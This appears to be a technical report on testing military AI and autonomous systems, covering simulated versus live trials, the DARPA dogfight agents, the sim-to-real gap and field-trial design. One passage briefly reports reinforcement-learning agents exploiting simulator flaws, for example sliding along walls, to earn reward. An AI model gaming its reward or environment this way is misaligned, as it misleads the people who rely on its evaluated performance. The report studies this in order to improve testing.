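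High correlations are harder to achieve than they sound, especially when the result is only success or failure. If the real and simulated systems each succeed 90 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.9 requires them to agree in about 98 per cent of trials. If they agree in 90 per cent of trials, the correlation is only 0.44, and testers still need 80 per cent of the original live trials. Testers also have to estimate the correlation from pairs of live and simulated trials. If ten pairs give a value of 0.9 and the results follow a normal distribution, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.62 to 0.98, so testers could need anywhere from 5 to 61 per cent of the original live trials.

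The method also requires the live trials to be a fair sample of the conditions in the large simulation. If the range closes whenever dust blows, the paired results will not show how simulated and live performance compare in dust. The calculation also concerns an average, so it does not let a programme claim 99 per cent reliability from 57 flawless flights instead of 299. A fault missing from the simulator can still appear in the flights the programme skipped.

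A different approach uses Bayesian statistics to combine earlier information with new results. SERC (2024), a systems-engineering research centre that works for the Pentagon, recommends such methods for carrying data from early prototypes into later evaluations. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining models and tests of differing realism, and uses target detection as its example. It notes that separate organisations run contractor, developmental and operational tests, which makes the results hard to combine.

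Pooling simulated and live results is difficult because testers must decide how far to trust the earlier, simulated data. Suppose a detector succeeds in 95 of 100 simulated trials and 15 of 20 live ones. If testers count the simulated trials in full, the combined success rate is 92 per cent. If they count each as a fifth of a live trial, it is 85 per cent, and if they ignore them, it is 75 per cent. The 120 results cannot determine the right weight, so testers should choose it from earlier validation and show how the answer changes with other weights. Paired trials avoid this judgement, which is a strong reason to use them where the same conditions can be run both in simulation and live.

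### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

The F-35 is a piloted fighter, not a machine-learning system, but it is an example of a major programme that made simulated trials a condition of finishing its tests. The testers flew open-air missions with two, four and eight aircraft against equipment that imitated the signals of ground radars. They still needed the Joint Simulation Environment to test against modern threats that are not available on open-air ranges, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the fiscal 2023 report by the operational test office, DOT&E. The simulator, at Patuxent River in Maryland, combines a software model of the aircraft with models of weapons, threats and friendly forces.

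The test team planned 64 simulated trials:

| Mission | Trials |
|---|---|
| Defence against enemy aircraft | 11 |
| Defence against cruise missiles | 22 |
| Combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences | 31 |

The last open-air trial ended in June 2021, but the simulator was not ready until September 2023. According to Breaking Defense (2023), technical problems and the pandemic delayed it. The National Academies committee had found that the main difficulty was integrating enough threats and supporting friendly systems to represent a whole theatre of war. On 1 September 2023, the programme's executive committee accredited the simulator with limitations. It still had 65 deficiencies against its requirements, including some in the models of the F-35, the threats and the battlespace. The operational test office reviewed the compensating measures, judged that the tests would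 be adequate and allowed them to proceed. AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test agency, reported that the last of the 64 missions ended on 21 September.

Even a perfect simulator would leave statistical uncertainty after so few trials. If the aircraft had succeeded in all 11 defensive missions against enemy aircraft, and the missions were independent trials of the same kind, its failure rate could still have been as high as 24 per cent. The real results are classified, so outsiders cannot judge how the aircraft performed or how much the 65 deficiencies mattered.

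The delay held up the formal decision on full-rate production more than production itself. Seapower's *F-35 Program Achieves Milestone C and Full-Rate Production* quotes a programme statement calling the simulator runs a "key gateway" to the decision, which the Pentagon made in March 2024. By then, Breaking Defense reported, manufacturers had delivered more than 990 aircraft under what was officially low-rate production. The following year's edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* said the decision came after nearly 13 years and 15 production lots. The simulated trials came too late to affect the original design or purchase of those aircraft, so any problems they revealed could be fixed only through repairs and upgrades.

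The committee had also criticised making one aircraft programme build a simulator for a whole theatre, because other programmes could use the same threat models. A joint Air Force and Navy organisation has since taken over the environment and its threat models, while the F-35 office maintains the aircraft model. Each new version of the aircraft's software still needs a matching model and fresh accreditation. In its account for fiscal 2024, the office expected accreditation for the next version in fiscal 2026, with test missions no earlier than the middle of that year.

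### A deep-learning radar and its digital twin

*A Digital Engineering Approach to Testing Modern AI and Complex Systems* (Guerci, Gogineni and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing a learned system in three phases and demonstrates them on a radar. In the baseline phase, testers run a digital twin many times under expected conditions. In the excursion phase, they change the conditions to represent known uncertainties. In the "Black Swan" phase, they use generative AI to look for damaging events that nobody anticipated. The details and figures below come from a 2025 blog summary with the same title.

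The simulated radar flew at 1,000 metres and 100 metres a second near the coast of southern California, searching for vehicles moving at 7 or 14 metres a second. It produced range-Doppler maps, grids that separate echoes by distance and by the change in frequency that motion causes. The team generated 5,000 maps with RFView and compared how accurately three neural networks located the vehicles. The location errors appear to be measured in grid cells, each about 30 metres long in range.

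| Network | Average range error | Average Doppler error | Missed-target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 4.90 | 3.60 | 0.00 |
| RetinaNet | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| YOLOv7 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

YOLOv7 had the smallest range error, equivalent to about 4.5 metres. In the excursion phase, the team increased the clutter power by 6 decibels, roughly a factor of four, and performance fell sharply. Performance improved when they then enlarged the simulated antenna from 10 × 5 elements to 20 × 10. This is a good use of simulation, because an antenna is much cheaper to change before it is built.

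For the third phase, the team trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial examples while another learns to distinguish them from the training examples. It generated a clutter map in under 4 milliseconds, compared with about 900 for RFView, so 5,000 maps would take about 20 seconds instead of an hour and a quarter. The maps reproduced terrain features such as rivers and lakes, but the summary does not describe any unexpected failure found with the method. Speed alone may not lead to such discoveries, because a generator trained on RFView's output learns the kinds of clutter that RFView can produce and has no information about physics that RFView leaves out.

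According to the abstract, the approach can meet military standards for statistical validation. Thousands of runs can make an average precise, but the reported errors describe performance inside the simulator, and the abstract includes no comparison with a real radar flight. Several of the researchers work for Information Systems Laboratories, which makes RFView, so an outside check would be especially useful. Testers could fly the radar along the same coast over trucks carrying satellite-navigation recorders, reproduce each pass in RFView, and compare the real and simulated errors for each pass.

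## Comparisons of simulated and live performance

The simulation gap is the difference between a system's performance in a simulator and in the real world. One of the most public military comparisons of the two comes from the Air Combat Evolution programme, run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. The programme used software that had learned to dogfight in a simulator to fly a real fighter.

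### The simulated dogfights of 2020

DARPA started with the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between eight teams that ended in August 2020. Each team wrote an agent, a program that reads the state of the fight and moves the controls of a simulated F-16. The winning agent, from a small firm called Heron Systems, used reinforcement learning. In this method, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward when they turn out well, and adjusts its parameters to earn more. Heron's agent trained on at least four billion examples against a league of 102 other agents, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*.

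On the last day, the agent won all five fights against an F-16 instructor, call sign Banger, who flew with replica controls and a virtual-reality headset. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) attributes the wins to the agent's very accurate shots as the two aircraft first met. Even if the fights were independent, five wins out of five are compatible with a true win rate as low as 55 per cent (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The fights probably weren't independent, because Banger was learning as he went and lasted longest in the fifth.

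The simulation also helped the agent by giving it the exact position and motion of both aircraft, which no real sensor provides. Banger had to look for his opponent through a headset, although he didn't feel the g-forces of a real fight. Instead of a gun, each aircraft had an invisible cone, 3,000 feet long and 1 degree wide, that damaged anything inside it. If 1 degree is the cone's full angle, the far end was about 52 feet across, slightly more than the length of an F-16. An agent could therefore score by keeping its nose pointed at its opponent, without deciding when to fire.

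The contest also left out the safety rules of air-combat training. Real pilots in training must stay at least 500 feet apart and may not take gunshots at angles above 135 degrees, which rules out nearly head-on attacks. Both sides routinely broke these limits. Banger told Aviation Week that habits built by the rules made him reluctant to take shots that the agent took freely. Part of the 5–0 score therefore reflects different habits rather than better flying, although the rules would not apply in a war. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the programme's manager described the win as one in "this limited environment".

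### From the simulator to a real F-16

The programme had planned to fly the agents on small drones next, but it skipped that step, which saved a year or more. It went straight to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that software can fly it with safety pilots on board. In December 2022, agents from four developers flew it against simulated opponents. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported no major issues but "some differences" from the simulated results, without giving their size.

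In September 2023, the X-62A fought F-16s flown by human pilots. Kohler (2024) wrote in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the distance in just over a second. Officials have kept the score secret, so outsiders cannot compare it with the 5–0 result. Ryan Hefron, then the programme's manager, confirmed that gaps remained between simulated and real tests, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024).

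Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reported that early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, and that the team added structural limits before the live flights. Another problem appeared only in the air, where pilots found that an agent from the company Shield AI closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance, and engineers built it into the training. In *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI claims immediate improvements in precision and safety but gives no figures.

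Shield AI also published its standards for flight. An agent was expected to win more than 90 per cent of the fights it began with an advantage, and to lose fewer than 10 per cent of those it began on the defensive. In the air, the crew would stop a fight if the aircraft dropped below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another. These standards are sensible, but the win rates depend partly on how good the practice opponents were.

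Kohler counted 21 flights in the campaign and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Engineers could load a new version while the aircraft waited to take off, and the crew could switch between versions in the air. This made development efficient, but the flights are weak evidence about any one version. If a single unchanged agent had flown all 21 without a failure, its failure rate per flight could still have been about 13 per cent. Many versions shared those flights, so the upper limit on each one's failure rate is much higher.

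### Did pilots switch the software off?

A manoeuvre that exactly matches the simulator's prediction can still alarm the pilot. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said that in DARPA's programme, many of the novel behaviours that had excited developers in simulation led test pilots to shut off the software and end the test (*Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

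The official accounts are hard to reconcile with Wallin's. Kohler wrote that pilots never used the safety switch during the dogfights, and Hefron said that pilots never had to take control during the flights leading up to them. Wallin's account is second-hand and gives no dates or numbers, so the official accounts deserve more weight on those flights. He may have been describing other tests, or pilots who ended a run early because they disliked it and did not count that as having to take control.

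Besides its pilots, the X-62A has automatic "safety trips" that monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. A statement that pilots never intervened therefore does not show how often the automatic system did. For a fair comparison with simulation, the Air Force would need to publish every disengagement and its cause.

Wallin's explanation is still plausible. A safety pilot has perhaps a second or two to decide whether a strange roll is a clever tactic or a fault, and a wrong guess could kill two crews. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) warns that novel tactics can hinder adoption if developers ignore the concerns of testers and operators, and recommends placing operators with developers early.

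Engineers can often tell whether a problem in a live flight came from an inaccurate simulator or from a manoeuvre the pilot wouldn't accept by feeding the recorded control commands back into the simulator. If the simulated aircraft departs from the real flight path within a few seconds, the physics needs correcting. Over longer periods, even a good simulator will drift away from the recording because small errors build up. If the paths match and the pilot still objected, better physics won't help, and the developers have to change what the system is rewarded for in training or show pilots the manoeuvre in a simulator beforehand.

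Early shutdowns also distort the live score. Suppose an agent flies 100 fights, pilots stop 20 of them, and the agent wins 72 of the other 80. Its win rate in completed fights is 90 per cent. If the stopped fights had continued, its win rate over all 100 could have been anywhere from 72 to 92 per cent. Testers should report the whole range, because pilots are most likely to stop the strangest manoeuvres, and the stopped fights may therefore differ from the completed ones.

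Another way to limit shutdowns is a filter that corrects dangerous commands before the aircraft obeys them. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes one based on control barrier functions, which restrict an aircraft more tightly as it nears a limit. If h is the height above a minimum altitude, such a filter can require

dh/dt ≥ −αh

With α set at 0.1 per second, an aircraft 2,000 feet above the minimum altitude may descend at up to 200 feet per second, but only 50 feet per second at 500 feet above it. The filter passed all 14 test points on the X-62A in September 2024, including some in which pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. A human was flying, so these tests do not establish how a learned agent would behave if the filter constantly corrected its commands.

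### Missile evasion and interception

In 2025, the Air Force Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin trained agents to evade missiles in a project called Have Remy. They then tested at least five agents in about half a dozen live flights, according to Aerospace America. The Aviationist (2026) reported that Lockheed Martin counted more than 100 test points and claimed "robust sim-to-real transfer". The participants agreed that the agents had moved successfully to real flight. Neither article gives evasion rates for the simulator and the aircraft, so the size of the gap between simulated and live performance is unknown.

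To turn left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. The manoeuvre might suit a drone. But if safety pilots reject everything that makes them feel ill, testers won't learn whether such a manoeuvre works.

In dogfight tests in 2024, an agent flew the X-62A while people locked onto the targets. In the HAVE HEAT tests, which ended in April 2026, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to lock onto a crewed T-38 jet by itself, and it completed 27 interceptions in eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. The report does not give the number of failed attempts, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. A fleet of such aircraft could fly one fixed version of an agent repeatedly,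 which the X-62A campaign did not do.

### Gaps measured in drones and robots

Research on smaller machines gives more detail about where a gap between simulated and live performance comes from. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a drone that had trouble in its early flights. The team could not tell whether the learned controller or the drone's perception was at fault, so it replaced the real target with a virtual one. In six engagements with a stationary virtual target and eight with a moving one, the controller flew much as it had in simulation.

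Those flights still revealed two differences between simulation and live flight. The controller had trained on 40 to 50 updates a second, but earlier flights had supplied only 10 to 20. A drone flying at 20 metres a second travels at most half a metre between updates at the training rate, and up to 2 metres at the slower rate. The simulation also ended each engagement at the target, so the controller had not learned what to do after passing it. The real drone kept flying, and in three of the six stationary engagements it then turned violently to bring the target back into view.

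For a direct comparison of scores, Li and colleagues built simulated copies of real robot-arm tasks in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024). They ran the same control programs, called policies, in both settings. One task was to move an object close to another:

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on real robot |
|---|---|---|
| RT-2-X | 78% | 73% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 44% | 63% |
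| RT-1, after 15% of training | 35% | 58% |
| RT-1-X | 32% | 45% |
| Octo-Base | 4% | 35% |
| RT-1, start of training | 5% | 2% |

The error averages about 16 percentage points but varies by policy. The simulator slightly overestimated the best policy and made Octo-Base appear almost useless, although Octo-Base succeeded on about a third of real attempts. No single correction, such as adding 16 points to every simulated score, would correct all of these results.

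### Five causes of the gap

Developers simplify a simulator's physics to make it run faster, or because some processes are hard to calculate at any speed. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) found simulation less informative for a weapon that fires fast-moving metal at tanks than for two other systems, because the physics of the impact was much more complicated. Soil causes a similar problem in simulations of ground vehicles. The distance needed to stop from speed v is v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity. At 15 metres a second, a vehicle stops in 14 metres if μ is 0.8 and in 29 metres if it is 0.4. A driving program could therefore pass tests in a simulator that treats loose sand as firm ground, but brake too late to avoid obstacles on real sand.

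Simulations that leave out clutter and weather can overstate a system's performance. Sunlit clouds, birds and warm rocks can all look like targets to an infrared sensor, so an aircraft simulated against a plain sky is much easier to find. A fourfold increase in the ground echo alone made the simulated radar described earlier much less accurate. Real clutter also changes shape and moves, so strengthening simulated clutter covers only part of the problem.

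Reinforcement learning can exploit simulator errors because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, whether or not that behaviour would work outside the simulator. Kadian and colleagues' *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020) compared robots in a laboratory with simulated robots in a scanned copy of it. When a simulated robot hit a wall, the software let it slide along the surface. The agents learned to use this as a shortcut, but a real robot that hits a wall tends to get stuck. A badly chosen reward can cause similar trouble even in a perfectly accurate simulator. DeMay and colleagues warn that extra rewards for apparently good behaviour often encourage unintended behaviour.

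Simulated opponents can be poor models of human behaviour, so agents that practise only against other software may never meet a tactic that a person would try. In the early AlphaDogfight events, Heron's agents dropped below the minimum altitude in almost half of their defensive situations, which lost them the fight. Banger, the human pilot, tried to exploit this weakness in his fifth fight by taking the combat low, but Heron had already fixed it. If Heron had relied on practice opponents that always stayed high, Banger might have won.

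**Guesses about enemy systems.** Have Remy's live flights used a real F-16 but a simulated missile, so they could expose errors in the model of the aircraft but not in the model of the missile. Suppose analysts believe a missile flying at 900 metres a second can turn at 30 g, when it can manage 40. Its tightest turn would have a radius of 2.1 kilometres, not the 2.8 they expect. An agent that had learned to escape just inside the wider turn would be hit, and more test flights against the simulated missile would not reveal the error.

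### Why more simulated runs leave bias untouched

Lockheed Martin reported billions of simulated missions in the training for Have Remy. Numbers like this matter for learning, but they add little to the accuracy of an evaluation. Suppose an agent really succeeds in 80 per cent of fights and a simulator puts the figure at 90. For n independent runs, the mean squared error of the simulated estimate is

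bias² + p(1 − p)/n

where p is the success rate in the simulator. The bias here is 0.1. After 100 runs, the typical error (the square root of the formula) is 10.4 percentage points. After 10,000 runs it is 10.0, and it stays there after a billion.

Live trials of the same agent have no simulator bias, so their typical error over n trials is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2/n. With 16 trials it is 10 points, the lowest error the simulator can reach in this example, and with 20 it is 8.9. A programme that can fly 20 representative trials would therefore get a more accurate estimate from them than from a simulator with a 10-point bias. If the bias were only 2 points, the programme would need 400 flights to match the simulator. Testers cannot know which case applies until they have compared some simulated and live results.

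### Remedies and their measured effects

Developers can vary the simulator's settings at random during training, a technique called domain randomisation. They might change the aircraft's weight, control delay and sensor noise from one run to the next. The agent then has to learn behaviour that works across the whole range, which the developers hope includes real-world conditions. One example is Have Remy, which used this method.

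OpenAI measured the effect of randomised training on a robot hand in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018). The hand had to turn a block to one requested position after another, up to a limit of 50. With randomisation, the median was 50 successes in simulation and 13 on the real hand. Without it, the median on the real hand was zero. Randomisation therefore improved real performance, but the real hand still reached only about a quarter of the simulated score.

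The range of simulated conditions has to include those the system will meet in live use. Choi and colleagues, in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion on Deformable Terrain* (2023), trained a four-legged robot on simulated ground that varied from soft beach sand to hard asphalt. The robot then ran on a real beach at about 3 metres a second, even though its feet sank completely into the sand. Simulations that varied only the friction of hard surfaces would have given no good reason to expect this result.

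Developers can also calibrate a simulator with field data. For a racing drone, Kaufmann and colleagues recorded real flights, modelled how they differed from simulated ones, and trained the controller further with those differences added to the simulation. *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the drone won 15 of 25 races against three human champions on a real course. The win record does not measure how much the calibration narrowed the gap between simulated and real flight.

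Kadian and colleagues measured how well their simulator predicted the real-world success of robot navigation agents. With the original settings, the correlation between simulated and real success across the agents was only 0.18. It rose to 0.84 after they adjusted the settings to fit the real results, which included stopping the simulated robots from sliding along walls. Their experiment used one type of robot in one laboratory, so the same settings might predict less well in another building.

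Field images can also help correct the look of a simulation. In *CyCADA* (2018), Hoffman and colleagues trained a network to label every pixel in street scenes from a video game, then tested it on real streets. It scored 21.7 out of 100 on a measure of how well the labelled areas overlap the true ones, compared with 67.4 when trained on labelled real scenes. Altering the game images to resemble real ones and training the network to treat both kinds alike raised the score to 39.5, which closed 39 per cent of the gap. In *DAFormer* (2022), Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool reached 68.3 with a stronger network, which scored 77.6 when trained on labelled real scenes. Both methods need real images from the target setting, but those images don't have to be labelled.

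*Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (Inkawhich et al., 2021) reports more than 95 per cent accuracy on measured radar images for networks trained only on simulated ones. The images came from an Air Force Research Laboratory collection of matching measured and simulated images of ten vehicle types. Inkawhich and colleagues used several methods, including altering the training images at random and combining several networks. But the makers of the collection could fit their computer models to the real vehicles, so the accuracy figure is probably too optimistic for a new enemy launcher that analysts must model from a few photographs.

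Another remedy is to build simulated scenes from real recordings. Li and colleagues placed photographs of the real workspace behind their simulated objects, and the 16-point average error in the table remained after this correction. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reconstructed whole scenes from video, including ropes and soft toys that bend when a robot touches them. Their simulated results correlated strongly with real ones. Lockheed Martin likewise says it recreated the X-62A's real behaviour in simulation and used the simulation to update agents within hours, but it has not published how much the match between simulated and real behaviour improved.

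A scene built from a recording is most accurate near the views the camera recorded. If a new agent flies behind a building that the original aircraft only passed in front of, the software has to generate the far side without footage of it. Recordings are therefore better for checking small changes to an agent than for testing a completely different tactic.

### When simulation can rank designs

A programme choosing between two designs does not always need accurate scores. A simulator will rank the designs correctly as long as any bias towards the worse one is smaller than the real difference between them. Suppose detectors A and B really find 80 and 70 per cent of targets. A simulator that adds 10 points to both scores reports 90 and 80, which is still the right order. But if B has learned to recognise an unrealistic shadow that the simulator draws, the simulator may add 22 points to B's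 score and only 10 to A's, making B appear better by 92 to 90.

The simulator ranked the robot-arm policies fairly well but predicted their absolute scores poorly. It put the best four policies in the correct order and swapped only the bottom two, even though two of the six scores were wrong by more than 20 points. The correlation between the two columns is about 0.86. Kadian and colleagues' original figure of 0.18 shows that a high correlation is not automatic.

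Simulator rankings are most dependable when the designs are similar, their real performance differs widely, and none of them trained in the simulator used to compare them, as when comparing two antenna sizes with the same detector. A simulator is a poor way to compare a hand-written autopilot with an agent that has practised in it billions of times, because only the agent has had the chance to exploit the simulator's errors.

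Have Remy ranked agents to choose which would fly. Lockheed Martin made dozens, and the best advanced through increasingly realistic simulators until a few reached the aircraft. This saves a great deal of flying, but the top-scoring agent in a large group tends to have been partly lucky or helped by a simulator error. If only the top-ranked agents fly, testers can't find out whether the rejected ones would have done better. Flying two or three agents from the middle of the ranking would require a few extra test points and would test the ranking directly.

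## Field trials with troops and opponents

The pilots aboard the X-62A are professional test pilots who could ask the software's developers for changes. In an operational test, ordinary troops use a system on real terrain against people trying to beat them, with the training and manuals that the service will supply.

Troops find faults that engineers miss, partly because they know less about the system. The engineer who designed a drone's display knows that a yellow box means an uncertain detection, but a tired corporal may take it for a confirmed target. Singh and Szajnfarber argue in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (2025) that testers have concentrated on the machine's performance and reliability and neglected how it works with its operators, which can change how well it performs.

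### Choosing measures and conditions

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, describes four steps in designing any test. Testers name the tasks the system has to do, choose measurable outcomes, list the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and pick runs that let them draw conclusions across those conditions. Porter and colleagues think AI leaves these steps unchanged but makes the usual techniques for carrying them out less effective.

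Testers also have to know whether a system contains AI. When the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked procurement programmes whether they involved AI, none replied, although by the Center's own count several hundred did. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that budgets or politics may have been part of the reason.

A platoon might use a small drone that searches for vehicles and sends alerts, and have to report each vehicle before it comes within 2 kilometres. A good measure is the share of vehicles the platoon reports in time, because it depends on the camera, the model, the radio and the soldier who reads the alert. CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a module may not track performance in operations, and favours revising the measures as those running a programme learn more. These revisions belong between trials, because changing a measure during a trial makes the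 early runs hard to compare with the later ones.

The time of each report is worth recording, as well as whether it came soon enough, because a platoon that succeeds with ten seconds to spare is closer to failing than one with five minutes. Under DoD's manual, testers should also measure how often a system performs unintended tasks, which a success rate leaves out. A drone might find every vehicle and still fly into airspace reserved for helicopters.

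For this drone, planners might choose five conditions with two settings each:

| Condition | Easier setting | Harder setting |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Day | Night |
| Air | Clear | Dusty |
| Ground | Open desert | Town |
| Vehicle | Moving | Parked |
| Opposing side | Drives normally | Uses nets and decoys |

### Sixteen runs instead of thirty-two

Five conditions, each with an easier and a harder setting, make 2⁵, or 32, combinations. A programme that can run only half of them should choose that half systematically rather than drop the inconvenient combinations. One good half is every combination with an odd number of harder settings. Five combinations have one harder setting, ten have three and one has all five, which makes 16.

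In algebraic terms, testers write −1 for an easier setting and +1 for a harder one, then keep the runs in which the five numbers multiply to +1. This keeps the design balanced. Each setting appears in eight runs, and each combination of two conditions, such as night with dust, appears in four. The results for light and air might look like this, with each figure averaging four runs:

| Vehicles reported in time | Clear | Dusty |
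|---|---|---|
| Day | 92% | 88% |
| Night | 86% | 66% |

Dust lowers the score by 4 points by day and 20 at night. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one condition depends on another. They call the average effect of a single condition, here a loss of 12 points for dust, a main effect. A team that started from a clear day and changed one condition at a time would measure a loss of 4 points for dust and 6 for darkness. Adding these losses, it would expect 82 per cent on a dusty night, 16 points too high.

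Changing one condition at a time is also inefficient. Testers would need 48 runs, eight for the starting point and eight for each change, to measure all five main effects as precisely as the half design does, and they would still learn nothing about interactions.

Using half the runs limits what the trial can estimate, because 16 results can determine at most 16 quantities. The half design uses them for the overall average, the five main effects and the ten pairwise interactions. Each estimate also includes a more complicated effect that the runs cannot separate out. The estimate for the interaction of light and air, for example, includes the three-way interaction of ground, vehicle and opposing side. If decoys work especially well beside parked vehicles in towns, part of the loss they cause will look like an extra loss on dusty nights.

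The half design therefore separates main effects and pairwise interactions only if the higher-order interactions are negligible. That assumption is often fair for engines and radios but riskier for a neural network, which may fail on odd combinations for reasons its makers cannot explain. If a result looks strange, testers can fly the other 16 combinations to complete the full set.

The half design also leaves no spare runs for estimating chance variation, so testers need to repeat some runs. If the repeats show a run-to-run standard deviation of 10 points, each main effect has a standard error of 5 points. The 12-point loss from dust is then fairly convincing, but the interaction is less so, because the 16-point difference between the day and night losses has a standard error of 10. With all 32 runs, that standard error would fall to about 7. A planner who sees the table above should test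 the drone on more dusty nights before advising commanders to avoid using it then.

### Assigning the runs

The order of the runs matters because people and weather change during a trial. If a platoon does all its daytime runs in the first week and its night runs in the second, the practice it gains in the first week will hide some of the harm darkness does to its performance. Random order prevents this, but testers cannot control daylight or dust storms, so they have to group some runs. Eight night runs spread over four nights are much better than eight on the same night, when a full moon could affect them all.

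Two platoons can split the full set of 32 combinations if one takes those with an odd number of harder settings and the other takes the rest. Any difference between the platoons is then mixed only with the five-way interaction, which few planners would need to measure. With 16 runs, a split between two platoons leaves one of the pairwise interactions inseparable from the difference between platoons. Planners should choose the pair whose interaction they think is least likely to matter, and record that choice before the trial.

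The software should stay the same throughout the trial. DoD's manual requires test plans to state when and how often developers train the models, including any training during a test event. If engineers retrain the drone's model after the eighth run, the first eight runs and the last eight test different systems.

### Recording unexpected behaviour

Testers fill in a score sheet for behaviour they anticipated. The manual also requires them to document unexpected outcomes and emergent behaviour, which it defines as unprogrammed patterns that arise when simpler components interact. To explain a drone's unexpected turn, engineers need the images the drone received, the model's outputs, the operator's commands and the true positions of the vehicles, all timestamped by the same clock.

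Porter and colleagues recommend building the recorder into the system so that exercises and operational missions also yield data. They also want the government to own rights to the decision software and its data, because commercial secrecy has already kept testers from seeing how several otherwise transparent systems work. If a programme waits until the trial to ask for this access, the contract may not provide it. Under the manual, test organisations therefore advise on contracts, including access to trained parameters and training methods.

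Some behaviour appears only when several systems work together. Eight products from different makers form 28 pairs, and each maker will probably have tested only its own product. Porter and colleagues propose a regular joint exercise in which autonomous systems and people operate together, with one organisation responsible for testing how they interact. Two accidents at sea illustrate why such testing is needed.

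### The drone-boat trials off California

In July 2025, the US Navy held a trial off California to showcase autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials were working on the software fault, another ran into its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Rival firms Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats. Reuters published videos of the collision, and *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes the moving boat hitting a wave and riding up just before the impact.

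Weeks earlier, in a separate Navy test, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers picked him up, and he declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, afterwards paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. Two people familiar with the matter described the pause as indefinite. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment on the accidents, so this explanation of the causes rests on one anonymous source.

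If that source is right, testing each boat on its own might have missed the problem. The hull can respond correctly to every command, and the autonomy software can issue sensible ones, while the connection between them drops a message or leaves it unclear which has control. Tests of the connection should include failures at awkward moments, such as during a tow, when a boat's mission software has no reason to be running but people are close by.

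The hazard of a stationary friendly boat is also easy to foresee. Planners could add it as a sixth condition, with the nearest boat either moving or stopped. The half design would then need 32 runs instead of 16. A smaller design exists, but it could not separate some pairwise interactions from each other. Planners leave out foreseeable conditions like this because each one looks minor but doubles the number of runs.

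Reuters did not report the number of runs or the hours at sea, so outsiders cannot calculate an accident rate. Two accidents would be alarming in ten outings but might be tolerable for prototypes in a thousand. The accidents do show that one successful demonstration proves little. In April, the Navy office that buys the boats had promoted a successful demonstration of software used to control BlackSea's vessels as a major advance.

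### Measuring people and machines together

A model can detect more targets than soldiers do and still make them less effective. Suppose soldiers find 75 per cent of vehicles with binoculars, but stop looking once they have a drone that finds 90 per cent. If its false alarms lead them to dismiss a fifth of its correct alerts, the platoon reports only 72 per cent (0.9 × 0.8), slightly fewer than without the drone. Testing the model alone would not reveal this, but testers can detect it by having the same platoons work with and without the drone, in varied order.

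Porter and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from behavioural science and sports statistics to test systems that work as part of a team. Sports statisticians, for instance, compare a team's results with a player on and off the field. A trial can do the equivalent by swapping one component at a time, for example by testing a new model with the same crew or a new crew with the same model.

DoD's manual lists usability, response time, workload and the quality of the instructions among the things to evaluate. Under the manual, testers also evaluate whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its expected performance limits, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. The manual sets no pass mark for any of these, so each programme has to devise its own tests.

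To measure how well an operator predicts a drone's behaviour, testers can pause a run, cover the screen and ask what the drone will do next. The overall score is misleading if the drone usually does the same thing. If it follows its normal search pattern after 90 of 100 pauses, an operator who always predicts that pattern scores 90 per cent without needing to understand the drone. Testers should score the other ten pauses separately and arrange more pauses just before the drone departs from its pattern.

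Testing whether operators notice that a system is outside its limits requires a different exercise. Testers can plant events beyond the approved conditions, such as dust thicker than the model was trained for, among normal ones. An operator might intervene in 14 of 20 planted events and 8 of 80 normal ones. Testers need both figures because an operator who always intervened would catch every planted event but make the drone useless. They should also record how long the operator took to intervene.

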